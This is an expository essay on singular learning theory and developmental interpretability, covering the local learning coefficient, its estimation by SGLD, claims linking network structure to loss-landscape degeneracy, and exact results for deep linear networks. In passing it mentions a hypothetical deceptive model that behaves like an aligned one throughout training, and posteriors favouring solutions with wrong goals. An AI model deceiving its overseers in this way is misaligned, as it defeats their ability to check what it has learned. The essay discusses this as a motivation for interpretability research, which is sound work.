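# Does the internal structure of a neural network correspond to singularities of its loss landscape?

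## Flat directions, singular points and the learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. It grew out of contact between AI alignment researchers and singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry.

The programme rests on the claim that some small changes to a trained network's weights reduce its accuracy little or not at all, and that which changes these are depends on the algorithm the network has learned. Researchers who could identify these changes by measurement would therefore learn something about the algorithm, perhaps without knowing beforehand what to look for.

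People differ widely in how strongly they claim that a network's internal structure corresponds to singularities of its loss landscape. Watanabe wrote that in singular models "the knowledge or grammar to be discovered corresponds to singularities in general", and Carroll repeats this line for newcomers in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose only that a model's development is deeply linked to degeneracy, and they call their evidence preliminary. Their claim is much weaker than Watanabe's, and explaining the difference requires some geometry.

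### Parameters and the functions they compute

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A parameter is one setting of all d weights, which is a point w in d-dimensional space. The training loss is the average prediction error at w on a finite sample, and the population loss L(w) is the average error over the whole distribution the sample came from. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves w slightly in the direction that lowers the training loss.

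Many parameters determine the same function from inputs to predictions. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard example from the attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a text. Two of its weight matrices, W_O and W_V, affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a different kind of example, in which one column of a weight matrix is all zeros. The matrix then ignores one of its inputs, so the weights in the preceding layer that produce this input can take any values without changing the function.

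Rescaling W_O and W_V gives a flat direction in every attention head, whatever the head has learned. Of the two examples, only the zero column can provide information about the solution, because its flat directions exist only where training has left that column at zero.

Classical statistics mostly assumes that models are regular. A model is regular if no two parameters give the same predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Otherwise it is singular, as neural networks are. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a small move in each direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures curvature. At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution exactly, the two matrices are equal, as Carroll's primer explains, and the loss has no quadratic rise in directions where they vanish.

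### The volume law

Take a local minimum w* of the population loss and a small ball around it in which no parameter does better. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in that ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ a positive rational number and m a positive integer. Watanabe proved the law for analytic losses, those that a power series describes near each point. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. They call λ the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and m the local multiplicity. (The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among the best parameters.)

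A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby parameters do almost as well. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, explain that when the error tolerance is already small, halving it adds about λ bits to the information needed to locate the acceptable parameters. In a regular model, λ is always d/2, half the number of weights. That is why *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats 2λ as a local effective dimension, and why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, equates a small λ with low effective complexity. "Complexity" here means how precisely the weights must be specified. Whether it also means how much computation the network does is an empirical question.

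Models with two weights, u and v, are enough to show how the law works. Each loss below is the average squared error of such a model when the correct output is always zero and the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The areas are measured within the square where u and v both run from −1 to 1.

| Loss | Model's prediction | Where the loss is zero | Hessian rank at the origin | λ | m | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area at ε = 0.000001 |
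|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | u·x₁ + v·x₂ | a point | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 |
| (u + v)² | (u + v)·x | a line | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | u²·x₁ + v²·x₂ | a point | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.0037 |
| u²v² | u·v·x | two crossing lines | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.224 | 0.032 |

For u² + v², the low-loss parameters fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so the exponent is 1. This is the regular case. Steepening one side of the bowl to 100u² + v² squeezes the disc into an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but the area still shrinks in proportion to ε. The LLC therefore doesn't measure curvature, and Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing it as the breadth of a basin. (Plenty of authors use the picture anyway, including Bushnaq and colleagues.)

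The loss (u + v)² depends only on the sum of the weights, so it is zero along the whole line v = −u. The low-loss region is a strip around that line with area 4√ε − ε, and the exponent drops to 1/2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and writing s for (u + v)/√2 turns the loss into 2s², which is an ordinary one-weight bowl and does not depend on the second coordinate.

The quartic u⁴ + v⁴ increases in every direction from the origin, though very slowly at first. Shrinking ε by a factor of 16 halves the width of the region in both directions, which quarters its area, so the exponent is again 1/2.

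Levine works through the remaining example, u²v², as the simplest case with a logarithm. The loss is below ε wherever |uv| is below √ε, which is a cross-shaped region around the axes. In one quadrant, for u between √ε and 1, v can go up to √ε/u, and integrating this gives √ε · log(1/√ε). The part with u below √ε adds another √ε. Over four quadrants the total is 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε). The exponent is again 1/2, but the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2.

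### Degenerate is not the same as singular

The last three minima in the table are all degenerate, meaning that in at least one direction the loss rises more slowly than the square of the distance, or not at all. Only u²v² has a set of best parameters with a singular point, which is where the two lines cross. For (u + v)² that set is a smooth line. The literature tends to call all three singular because a statistical model counts as singular if its Fisher matrix loses rank anywhere. This usage makes the claim that internal structure corresponds to singularities sound more geometrical than the evidence for it usually is. An experiment that finds a low LLC shows that the minimum is degenerate, but doesn't show that the set of best parameters has a singular point there.

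The LLC can be the same at a crossing as at nearby points on the lines that cross. Near u = 0 and v = 1/2, for example, the loss u²v² looks like u²/4, which is flat in v. The LLC there is 1/2, as it is at the origin, and only the multiplicity differs. More complicated crossings do lower the LLC. With three lines through the origin, as in u²v²(u + v)², it is 1/3 at the origin and still 1/2 elsewhere on the lines. Something similar happens in real architectures. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a formula derived for nonsingular points of the optimal set can give values far from known learning coefficients, and derives new bounds that cover the singular points.

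The model u·v·x also shows that a crossing can depend on what the network has to learn. If the correct output is x instead of zero, the architecture stays the same but the loss becomes (uv − 1)², whose minima form the two separate branches of a hyperbola and never cross. The LLC is 1/2 in both cases, so measuring λ alone would not reveal the difference.

Counting flat directions with the Hessian does worse. When the loss is either quadratic or constant along every direction, the LLC is half the Hessian's rank, which Bushnaq and colleagues write as half the difference between the number of weights and the number of free weights. This formula works for the first two rows of the table but gives zero for the last two, which would mean that no weight affects the loss.

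The LLC has the advantage of not depending on the choice of coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse does not change it, because such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which cannot alter the exponent that the LLC measures. Hessian-based measures of flatness lack this advantage, since rescaling two layers of a network against each other can change their values even though the network still computes the same function.

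The definition's limit ε → 0 also has a drawback. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a single weight with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c. Well above c, the quartic term dominates and the volume shrinks with exponent 1/4. Very close to the minimum, the quadratic term dominates and the exponent is 1/2. The LLC is therefore 1/2 for any nonzero c, however small. But a trained network never sits exactly at a minimum, and the value at the coarser scale may well be more useful for interpretability. The crossing in the table has a similar problem, because the effect of the logarithmic factor fades slowly as ε shrinks. Between the two tolerances shown, the crossing's area shrinks as if the exponent were about 0.43.

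Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that, unless a network is already optimal on its data, two parameter settings can have the same average loss but compute different functions, each doing better on different inputs. The LLC of the ordinary loss does not distinguish between these settings. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using a "behavioural loss" instead, which measures how much the outputs at a given parameter setting differ from those of the original network.

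### Free energy and the Bayesian posterior

The volume exponent matters to statisticians because of its role in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability density φ over all parameters, and after n samples gives each parameter w a weight proportional to exp(−n·L_n(w))·φ(w), where L_n is the average loss on the sample. The resulting distribution is the posterior. The free energy F_n of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the total weight in that region, so a region with lower free energy holds a larger share of the posterior.

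For the neighbourhood of a minimum w*, Watanabe's formula in its local version is

F_n = n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

The middle terms follow roughly from the volume law. After n samples, the posterior density is negligible at parameters whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum. The remaining region has volume V(1/n), which is about n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of this volume is λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n. In a regular model λ is d/2, and the formula reduces to the familiar penalty of ½·log n per weight.

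Lau and colleagues assume that the minimum is at least as degenerate as any equally good parameter nearby, and that the model satisfies a bound on how much its log-likelihood ratios vary. They say it is unclear how reasonable the second assumption is for real data.

Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but their LLCs differ by 2. After n = 10,000 samples, the posterior odds favour the more degenerate one by about 10,000², or a hundred million to one, ignoring bounded terms. If the losses differ, accuracy trades off against degeneracy, and accuracy counts for more as n grows. For example, suppose the more complex solution has an LLC higher by 5 and a loss lower by 0.001. The simpler solution keeps most of the posterior until n reaches about 55,000, when 0.001·n overtakes 5·log n and the posterior shifts to the more complex one. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and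 colleagues (2025) warn that this trade-off could be dangerous for AI alignment, because with too little data the posterior could favour a simple solution with the wrong goals over a more complex one that has the right goals and fits better.

*Patterning* (2026) goes further and says that the LLC determines which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss. This may be true, but the formula only compares regions of parameter space. Applying it to two algorithms requires showing separately that they occupy different regions and that their LLCs differ.

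All of this concerns Bayesian learning, which nobody uses to train large networks. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that gradient descent need not find the parameters that are most probable under the posterior. Their working hypothesis is that training at step t behaves like the posterior at some sample size that increases with t. Some evidence weakly supports this. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC was lower and test accuracy higher, even though most of the training losses had fallen to almost zero. This suggests that the optimiser's settings affect which kind of minimum it reaches, but it is far from showing that the optimiser selects minima with the odds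 in the previous example.

### Estimating the coefficient

No one can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ by sampling parameters near the trained one and recording how much the loss rises. Suppose the data have no sampling noise, and we draw parameters with probability proportional to exp(−t·L(w)) near a minimum where V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. The average excess loss is then exactly λ/t, so multiplying it by t gives λ.

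The recipe has four steps.

1. Soften the posterior. Multiply the loss in the exponent by an inverse temperature β = 1/log n, so that t becomes n/log n. Watanabe showed that at this temperature the average of n·L_n exceeds its minimum by λ·log n to leading order.
2. Keep the sampler close to w*. Lau and colleagues add a penalty (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² to the exponent, a soft spring in place of the hard boundary of the ball.
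3. Draw parameters by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from w*, each step adds −(η/2)·[nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] to w, plus Gaussian noise of variance η in every coordinate. Here L_B is the loss on a small random batch of data and η is the step size. This amounts to gradient descent on a spring, with noise.
4. Average the loss over the sampled parameters, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ. The result is the estimate of λ.

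With a million samples nβ is about 72,400, so an average excess loss of 0.001 gives an LLC of about 72.

If the sampler's steps are too large, the numbers diverge, and if they are too small, the chain ends before it has explored anything. If the spring holding the sampler near w* is too weak, the sampler can move to a better solution nearby, and the excess loss then no longer describes w*. Hoogland and colleagues check for these failures by plotting the running estimate of each chain. They also replace n/log n in the recipe with m/log m, where m here is the batch size. For their language model, with batches of 100, this is only about 22. The sampler therefore runs at a higher temperature, and its estimate measures degeneracy at a coarse scale. Estimates made with the same settings can be compared with each other, but they are less reliable as absolute values.

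The theory behind the estimator also has gaps. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient they obtain with the spring equals the true LLC. Furman and Lau point out that computing gradients on small batches loses the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of local volume, criticizes the spring as ad hoc and the sampler for needing many passes through the data before it settles. Much of the later work also applies the estimator in the middle of training, at points that are not minima, where the LLC is not defined. One can test how well the estimator works in practice on deep linear networks, where the true values are known.

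### Circuits and ablation

The claim also concerns internal structure, which researchers mostly study in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of network components, such as attention heads, together with the quantities they pass to one another, which jointly carry out some recognisable computation. Researchers have to intervene on a component to test its role, because the network may not use it even if its activity correlates with the computation. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter sets a component's output to zero, or to its average, and measures how much the predictions worsen. In activation patching, the experimenter overwrites an internal value with the one it takes on a different input and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Such experiments don't always reveal a tidy program. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a network trained on modular addition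 in which removing certain parts improves the loss, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect learned algorithms often to resemble bundles of partial programs and rules of thumb.

Ablation switches off a whole component, while the LLC depends on how the loss changes when the trained weights move slightly. A head can matter a great deal under ablation and still have many flat directions in its weights, so the two measurements need not agree.

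## What the claim says and what would count against it

Watanabe's remark that the knowledge to be discovered "corresponds to singularities" comes from his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. In *Singularities in Learning Theory* (2006), he had made the narrower point that a learning machine has singularities in its parameter space if it estimates hidden variables or the structure of the distribution behind its data. By singularities he meant degenerate Fisher matrices. His *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) makes the same point about almost all models that extract hidden structure. These statements are about classes of models, and they don't imply that the degeneracies around a particular network's weights would show what it has learned.

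Watanabe comes closer to that on his website, *singular learning theory*, where he writes that in deep learning a sub-model corresponds to an algebraic variety (the solution set of a system of polynomial equations) in parameter space. A small network shows what he probably means. Suppose it computes a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), using two hidden units, but the data come from a single unit, a₀·tanh(b₀x). The network fits the data if its first unit matches that unit and its second contributes nothing, either because c = 0 (with d free) or because d = 0 (with c free). It also fits if both units have the correct inner weight and their outer weights sum to the correct value (b = d = b₀ and a + c = a₀). Each of these three cases gives a line in the four-dimensional parameter space, and the line for c = 0 crosses the other two. If the data had required two different units, the best parameters would have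 been isolated points. The shape of the optimal set therefore depends on how many units the data require, and in this sense Watanabe's remark is true.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has applied the idea to computer programs as well as neural networks. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021), which he co-wrote, treats codes for Turing machines as singularities. In a 2024 interview with the podcast host Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he recalled that he at first saw no use for the theory in AI alignment. By mid-2023 he had changed his mind and sketched how researchers might study structure in networks the way developmental biologists study it in organisms.

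The research agenda that grew out of this in July 2023 was mostly about timing. It conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, without expecting all of a network's knowledge to arise in such transitions. It described a link between circuits and singularities as something that might eventually emerge.

By 2025 the claim was worded more boldly. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland presented the hypothesis that the geometry of the loss landscape reflects the algorithms a model has learned, and proposed using the geometry to infer those algorithms. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues described a causal chain in which patterns in the data shape the geometry of the loss landscape, which shapes the course of training and, through it, the model's structure. In 2026, *Patterning* linked the LLC to which algorithms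 the posterior favours, while the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* gave developmental interpretability the more modest aim of characterising how models learn.

Watanabe has also said what sounds like the opposite. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote him as writing in 2024 that the role of a parameter in a singular model is not uniquely determined, so checking the parameter cannot show whether the model has learned what its designer intended. The two remarks are compatible if the information lies in the neighbourhood of a parameter rather than in the parameter itself, but researchers need to show that it does.

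### Four claims

People who say that structure corresponds to degeneracy may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it says | Supporting observation | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Degeneracy changes during training when structure forms | The LLC changes course in the same window in which ablation shows a circuit forming, in run after run | Circuits regularly form while the LLC carries on as before, or it jumps and nothing forms |
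| Amount | The LLC ranks solutions or components by how much computation they contain | The LLC correctly ranks networks whose workings researchers know independently | Of two solutions with equal loss, the one that computes more has the lower LLC |
| Distinction | Two algorithms for the same function have different local geometry | Networks that agree on every input but use different algorithms differ consistently in geometry | Two such networks have the same geometry |
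| Recovery | The algorithm can be read off the geometry alone | Someone who sees only geometric measurements describes a circuit, and interventions confirm the description | Such descriptions do no better than guesses, or different algorithms share one geometry |

The timing claim is the easiest to support, perhaps too easy, because a network usually becomes both more capable and less degenerate as it trains. Capability and the LLC rising together is therefore weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be a plateau, a drop or a sudden rise in the LLC when a structure forms. Murfet suspects that in large models such changes are confined to some of the weights and some of the data. A model may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents while an unrelated structure forms elsewhere, so neither the loss nor the overall LLC need change abruptly. This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard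 to refute, since any negative result could be explained by the experimenter having looked at the wrong weights. A convincing test would specify in advance which weights and data to examine.

Proponents state the amount claim quite strongly. Murfet told Filan that a network makes its geometry complex "in proportion to how much it has learned", and Hoogland compares the LLC to the length of a program. Joar Skalse disputes this claim, arguing that one can construct models in which the flattest solution is not the simplest.

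The two-unit network already poses some difficulty for the claim. At the duplicated solution, changing a + c, or the average of b and d weighted by a and c, raises the loss quadratically. Separating b and d while keeping that average fixed changes the output only in proportion to the square of the gap, so the loss rises with the gap's fourth power. The remaining direction, in which a rises and c falls by the same amount, is flat. The three non-flat directions contribute 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 to the LLC, which is therefore 5/4. If the second unit is instead switched off at its output, with d different from zero and from ±b₀, the loss rises quadratically in a, b and c and is flat in d, so the LLC is 3/2.

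The duplicated solution therefore has the lower LLC, even though it has two working units and the other solution has only one. A defender of the amount claim could correctly reply that the LLC measures how precisely the weights must be set, and that duplicates need less precision. But if "amount of computation" just means required precision, the claim is true by definition and no experiment can test it.

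The same example supports the distinction claim, because the two solutions compute the same function but have different LLCs. This can happen because the loss near a parameter depends on the functions that nearby parameters compute, and small changes to a pair of duplicate units produce different functions from small changes to a unit that is switched off. It matters a lot for AI safety whether the LLC can also differ between algorithms that differ in more interesting ways. Hoogland's motivating case is a deceptive model that behaves exactly like an aligned one throughout training.

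A smooth, invertible change of weights would refute the distinction claim if it preserved the loss everywhere nearby and turned a network running one algorithm into a network running another. Every coordinate-independent measurement of local geometry would then be the same for both networks. Equal LLCs alone would not refute the claim, because points with the same LLC can differ in other aspects of their geometry.

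The recovery claim implies the distinction claim, because if two different algorithms had the same geometry, no one could tell from the geometry which one a network had learned. Hoogland models the recovery claim on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches proofs with programs and propositions with types. In his version, programs would correspond to singularities, the parts of a program to the geometric parts of a singularity, and the lines of a proof to the phase transitions of training. If this held, he says, researchers could perhaps extract almost everything they care about from geometry. He presents it as the most ambitious possibility, and nobody has established it for neural networks.

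Nobody seems to hold the converse, that all degeneracy reflects learned structure. Murfet calls some symmetries "boring" because they come from the architecture, as the rescaling of W_O and W_V does. He finds the theory interesting only because different kinds of solution also have different kinds of degeneracy. But anyone who concludes from a flat direction that the network has learned something is assuming the converse, at least for that direction, and has to rule out the architecture as its source.

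### Why a correspondence is hard to test

The claim relates a network's internal structure to the geometry of its loss landscape, but only the geometry has a definition. Hoogland refers to features and circuits, "however you want to talk about internal structure", and elsewhere lists control flow, error correction and memory management as candidates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the question of interpretation versus truth as an open problem for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

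A Turing machine's internal structure is known because its code is the program. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) can therefore seek a structure-preserving map from programs to singularities, and it develops a view of statistics, structural Bayesianism, from that map. A trained network has no such code, so researchers instead use circuits confirmed by ablation and patching as the comparison. A mismatch could then result from an error in the circuit analysis.

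A single noisy LLC estimate also contains too little information to determine which of the 65,536 possible subsets of sixteen attention heads forms a circuit. It isn't even enough to determine how the total is split between two parts. When the loss is a sum of two terms that depend on separate weights, their LLCs add, so a total of 3 could come from parts of 1 and 2 or from two parts of 1.5.

Proponents' answer is to measure more. Researchers can vary only the weights of a single head, or record how the losses on different pieces of data vary together across nearby parameters. Murfet describes the matrix of these covariances as giving finer information than the LLC. With n pieces of data, it has n(n+1)/2 distinct entries, which may well be enough to describe a circuit. But the more measurements researchers can choose from, the more likely one is to match a known circuit by chance. The recovery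 claim therefore needs tests on circuits that were not used to choose the measurement.

### Theorems, correlations and analogies

The literature supports its statements in very different ways, and it helps to know which is which.

Watanabe's results are theorems about Bayesian learning. Besides the free energy formula, he proved that the generalisation error, which measures how far the learner's predictions are from the true distribution, is on average about λ/n after n samples. He connects the two results by noting that the expected generalisation error equals the expected increase in free energy from one more sample, which increases λ·log n by about λ/n. For a regular model with d weights, the expected error is about d/(2n). The theorems assume, among other things, that the log-loss is analytic and that the prior is confined to a bounded region. They concern the posterior and its predictions,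 and they involve no circuits or algorithms.

The theorems also don't guarantee that the posterior will jump between solutions at realistic sample sizes. The formulas are asymptotic, and Murfet points out that lower-order terms could prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems. Experiments are needed to check whether the transitions occur in practice.

For trained networks, the evidence consists of measured correlations and interventions. Murfet says that extending the prediction from the posterior to gradient descent is "not a theoretically justified step", though it suggests what to look for. He expects that if LLCs keep matching independent measures of structure, people will come to regard the missing proof as unimportant in practice. That seems reasonable for the claims about timing and amount. But a correlation could hold for years and still fail in a model that had learned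 to behave deceptively, which is the case Hoogland worries about.

The comparison with physics is partly exact. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, describes a mathematical equivalence. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, the loss corresponds to the energy of a physical system, and the posterior corresponds to the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state at a given temperature. A phase transition is then a sudden shift of the posterior from one region to another as n grows.

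However, a single training run is one moving point, and the 2023 agenda acknowledged that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for an individual particle. Calling a sudden change during training a phase transition is therefore a conjecture. Hoogland's comparison of today's AI to steam engines before thermodynamics is an even looser analogy. It may be a good argument for funding theoretical work, but it isn't evidence that this theory is right.

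The other main analogy is with embryology. Hoogland shows a map of a developing zebrafish embryo in which lines of cells repeatedly branch into more specialised types. He suggests that a network may be easier to understand by studying its transitions, because there are logarithmically fewer transitions than final states.

This is true of the path to a single cell type but not of the whole tree. With 1,024 final types and two branches at each fork, each type is ten forks from the start, but the tree has 1,023 forks. There is a saving only if the same few transitions recur, as when ten independent switches produce 1,024 combinations. Neural networks might develop like that, but showing it would require evidence from networks.

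### The deflationary reading

A sceptic can accept most of the evidence and find it unremarkable. Changing a weight that the network uses changes the output and usually raises the loss, while an unused weight can change freely. A network that uses more of its weights will therefore tend to have a higher LLC, and the LLC will tend to rise when a circuit forms. Hoogland's own example can be explained this way, without algebraic geometry. A ReLU unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, so if its input is never positive, the weights that carry its output onward can take any value without affecting the loss.

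Murfet partly agrees. He calls it "in some sense tautological" that the geometry of the population loss is the study of the constraints implicit in the data. But he adds that geometry describes how constraints combine. For example, u² + v² is zero only if both u and v are zero, while u²v² is zero if either is. Geometers break complicated constraints into simpler ones joined in these ways, and Murfet hopes that something similar will connect structure in data with structure in the loss landscape.

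The two-unit network shows that the deflationary reading leaves something out. Removing either duplicate takes away part of the output, and changing any one of the four weights alone raises the loss. Yet the pair has more freedom than a working unit beside one that is switched off, because a change in one duplicate can offset a change in the other. Ablating components one at a time shows that each is in use but not that they are interchangeable. The LLC is sensitive to such joint changes, although its value alone doesn't identify them.

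The strong reading therefore has to be about relations between components, and it has to yield predictions that methods needing less computation miss. It would gain support if geometric measurements distinguished two networks with the same outputs and similar ablation scores, or revealed an overlooked connection between components that patching then confirmed. Better agreement between the LLC and ablation scores would not support it, since the sceptic expects that too. Any comparison should give the rival methods equal computation, because sampling thousands of nearby parameters takes far more than switching off a few heads.

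## Deep linear networks, where the learning coefficient is known exactly

The four claims are easiest to check where researchers know both what a network has learned and the exact geometry around its weights. The main example is deep linear networks, which multiply the input x by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear step in between, to give the output W_N···W₂W₁x. The product P = W_N···W₁ is itself a matrix, so a single linear layer with weights P could compute the same function.

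Everything such a network learns is in P. Like any matrix, P is a sum of channels, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, scaled by a strength called a singular value. The rank of P is the number of channels with nonzero strength. The rank, directions and strengths therefore fully describe the learned structure.

Although these networks compute only linear functions, their training dynamics are nonlinear. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a channel strengthens slowly at first and then very quickly once it is strong enough. They tested their predictions on handwritten digits, using networks of up to 100 layers.

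### The exact formula

In 2005, Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out the learning coefficient for two weight matrices. Suppose the network has p inputs, h hidden units and q outputs, and the correct function is a matrix B of rank r. Subtract r from each width to get the leftover widths p′, h′ and q′. If none of these exceeds the sum of the other two, then

λ = r(p + q − r)/2 + (2p′h′ + 2p′q′ + 2h′q′ − p′² − h′² − q′²)/8,

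with another 1/8 added if p′ + h′ + q′ is odd. The multiplicity is 2 in the odd case and 1 otherwise. If one leftover width does exceed the sum of the other two, the second term is half the product of the two smaller ones, and the multiplicity is 1.

The first term comes from fitting the r channels. Specifying a matrix of rank r takes r(p + q − r) numbers, and each adds 1/2 to the coefficient, as in a regular model. The second term is the coefficient of a smaller network, with r fewer units in every layer, whose target output is zero.

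Aoyagi extended the result to any number of layers in 2024. In her theorem, which Lau and colleagues restate, only the narrowest layers matter. One selects ℓ + 1 layers such that every selected leftover width is smaller than every other, and such that the sum S of the selected widths is at least ℓ times the largest of them and less than ℓ times the smallest of the others. Writing Δᵢ for the selected widths, the second term becomes

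½·Σ ΔᵢΔⱼ − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

where the sum runs over pairs of selected layers and a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1). The multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) also treats networks with biases. Together, the biases only add a constant to each output, so they raise λ by q/2.

Adding layers lowers the learning coefficient λ, even though it adds weights. If every layer has 100 units and the correct output is always zero, λ is 5,000 with one weight matrix, 3,750 with two and 2,750 with ten. Lau and colleagues plot the same trend for random networks with up to 800 hidden layers. The three 100-unit networks compute the same function but have different coefficients, so the LLC can at best compare amounts of computation within one architecture.

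### Eight weights

The formula is easiest to understand for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the four entries of P = W₂W₁ and the corresponding entries of B.

Suppose B has rank 2. Both weight matrices are then invertible at every solution, so we can use the four entries of W₁ and the four entries of P as coordinates instead of the eight weights. The loss rises quadratically in the entries of P and doesn't depend on the entries of W₁, so λ = 4/2 = 2, with multiplicity 1.

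If B has rank 1, the determinant of P must be zero, so W₁ or W₂ must have zero determinant. The solutions form two four-dimensional surfaces, which cross where both determinants are zero. Near the crossing, after a smooth change of coordinates, the loss behaves like three squares plus u²v², where u and v measure how far W₁ and W₂ are from losing rank. The three squares contribute 3/2 to λ and u²v² contributes 1/2, so λ is again 2, but the multiplicity is now 2. The u²v² term is the pair of crossing lines from the earlier table.

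If B is zero, both matrices have rank 1 in the largest family of solutions, and the outputs of W₁ all lie along one line, which W₂ maps to zero. This family has five dimensions and the loss rises quadratically in the other three, so λ is 1.5, with multiplicity 1.

Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula gives the same values: 12/8 = 1.5 for rank 0, 3/2 + 3/8 + 1/8 = 2 for rank 1, and 2 + 0 = 2 for rank 2.

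These are the values at the most degenerate solutions. The table also gives values at some other solutions, and the LLC when only one of the matrices may vary, which researchers call a weight-refined LLC.

| Rank of P | Rank of W₁ | Rank of W₂ | λ | m | λ, only W₁ varies | λ, only W₂ varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
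| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

So λ alone doesn't identify the rank, one of the simplest facts about a linear network. The multiplicity m differs between rank 1 and rank 2 only at the crossing. With four hidden units instead of two, it doesn't differ even there, because the formula gives λ = 2 and m = 1 for all three ranks.

More elaborate measurements of the same landscape would not always help. Wherever one of the two matrices is invertible, the coordinates from the rank-2 case work again, and the loss has four quadratic directions and four flat ones whatever the rank of B. A smooth change of coordinates therefore maps the neighbourhood of such a rank-0 solution onto that of a rank-2 solution without changing the loss, so no coordinate-independent measurement can distinguish them. This is a counterexample to the recovery claim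 if "geometry" means only the shape of the total loss near one solution. It doesn't refute the distinction claim, which is about networks that compute the same function.

The weight-refined values are much more informative. When only W₁ varies, λ equals the rank of W₂, and when only W₂ varies, it equals the rank of W₁. In this network, the two refined values and the overall λ always determine the rank of P. The refined values depend on which weights belong to which layer, information that the overall geometry lacks. But none of these values determines the directions, because rotating the inputs and outputs turns B into a different matrix of the same rank and rotates the loss landscape without changing its shape.

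The amount claim holds only in part. At the most degenerate solutions, λ never falls as the rank rises. With two matrices and 100 units in every layer, λ is 3,750 at rank 0, 4,687.5 at rank 50 and 5,000 at rank 100. But a network of this size also has an LLC of 5,000 when W₁ is zero and W₂ is invertible. That network outputs zero for every input, yet its LLC is higher than that of the most degenerate rank-50 solution.

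Training may avoid such cases. Gradient descent with very small steps conserves the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, so if the weights start near zero, it stays near zero. Both weight matrices then end up with about the same rank as B, which puts the network close to the most degenerate solutions. The ranking by λ may therefore hold for networks trained this way, even though it fails for solutions in general.

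### Testing the estimator

Mathematicians mostly have only bounds on the coefficient for nonlinear networks, such as those in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, so they test the SGLD estimator mainly on linear ones. Furman and Lau note that the first version of the method recovered known coefficients only in models with two weights. They and Lau's group then generated random linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The smallest networks had 2 to 5 hidden layers of 5 to 50 units, and the largest had up to 40 layers of up to 3,000 units. Each class contained 54 to 100 networks.

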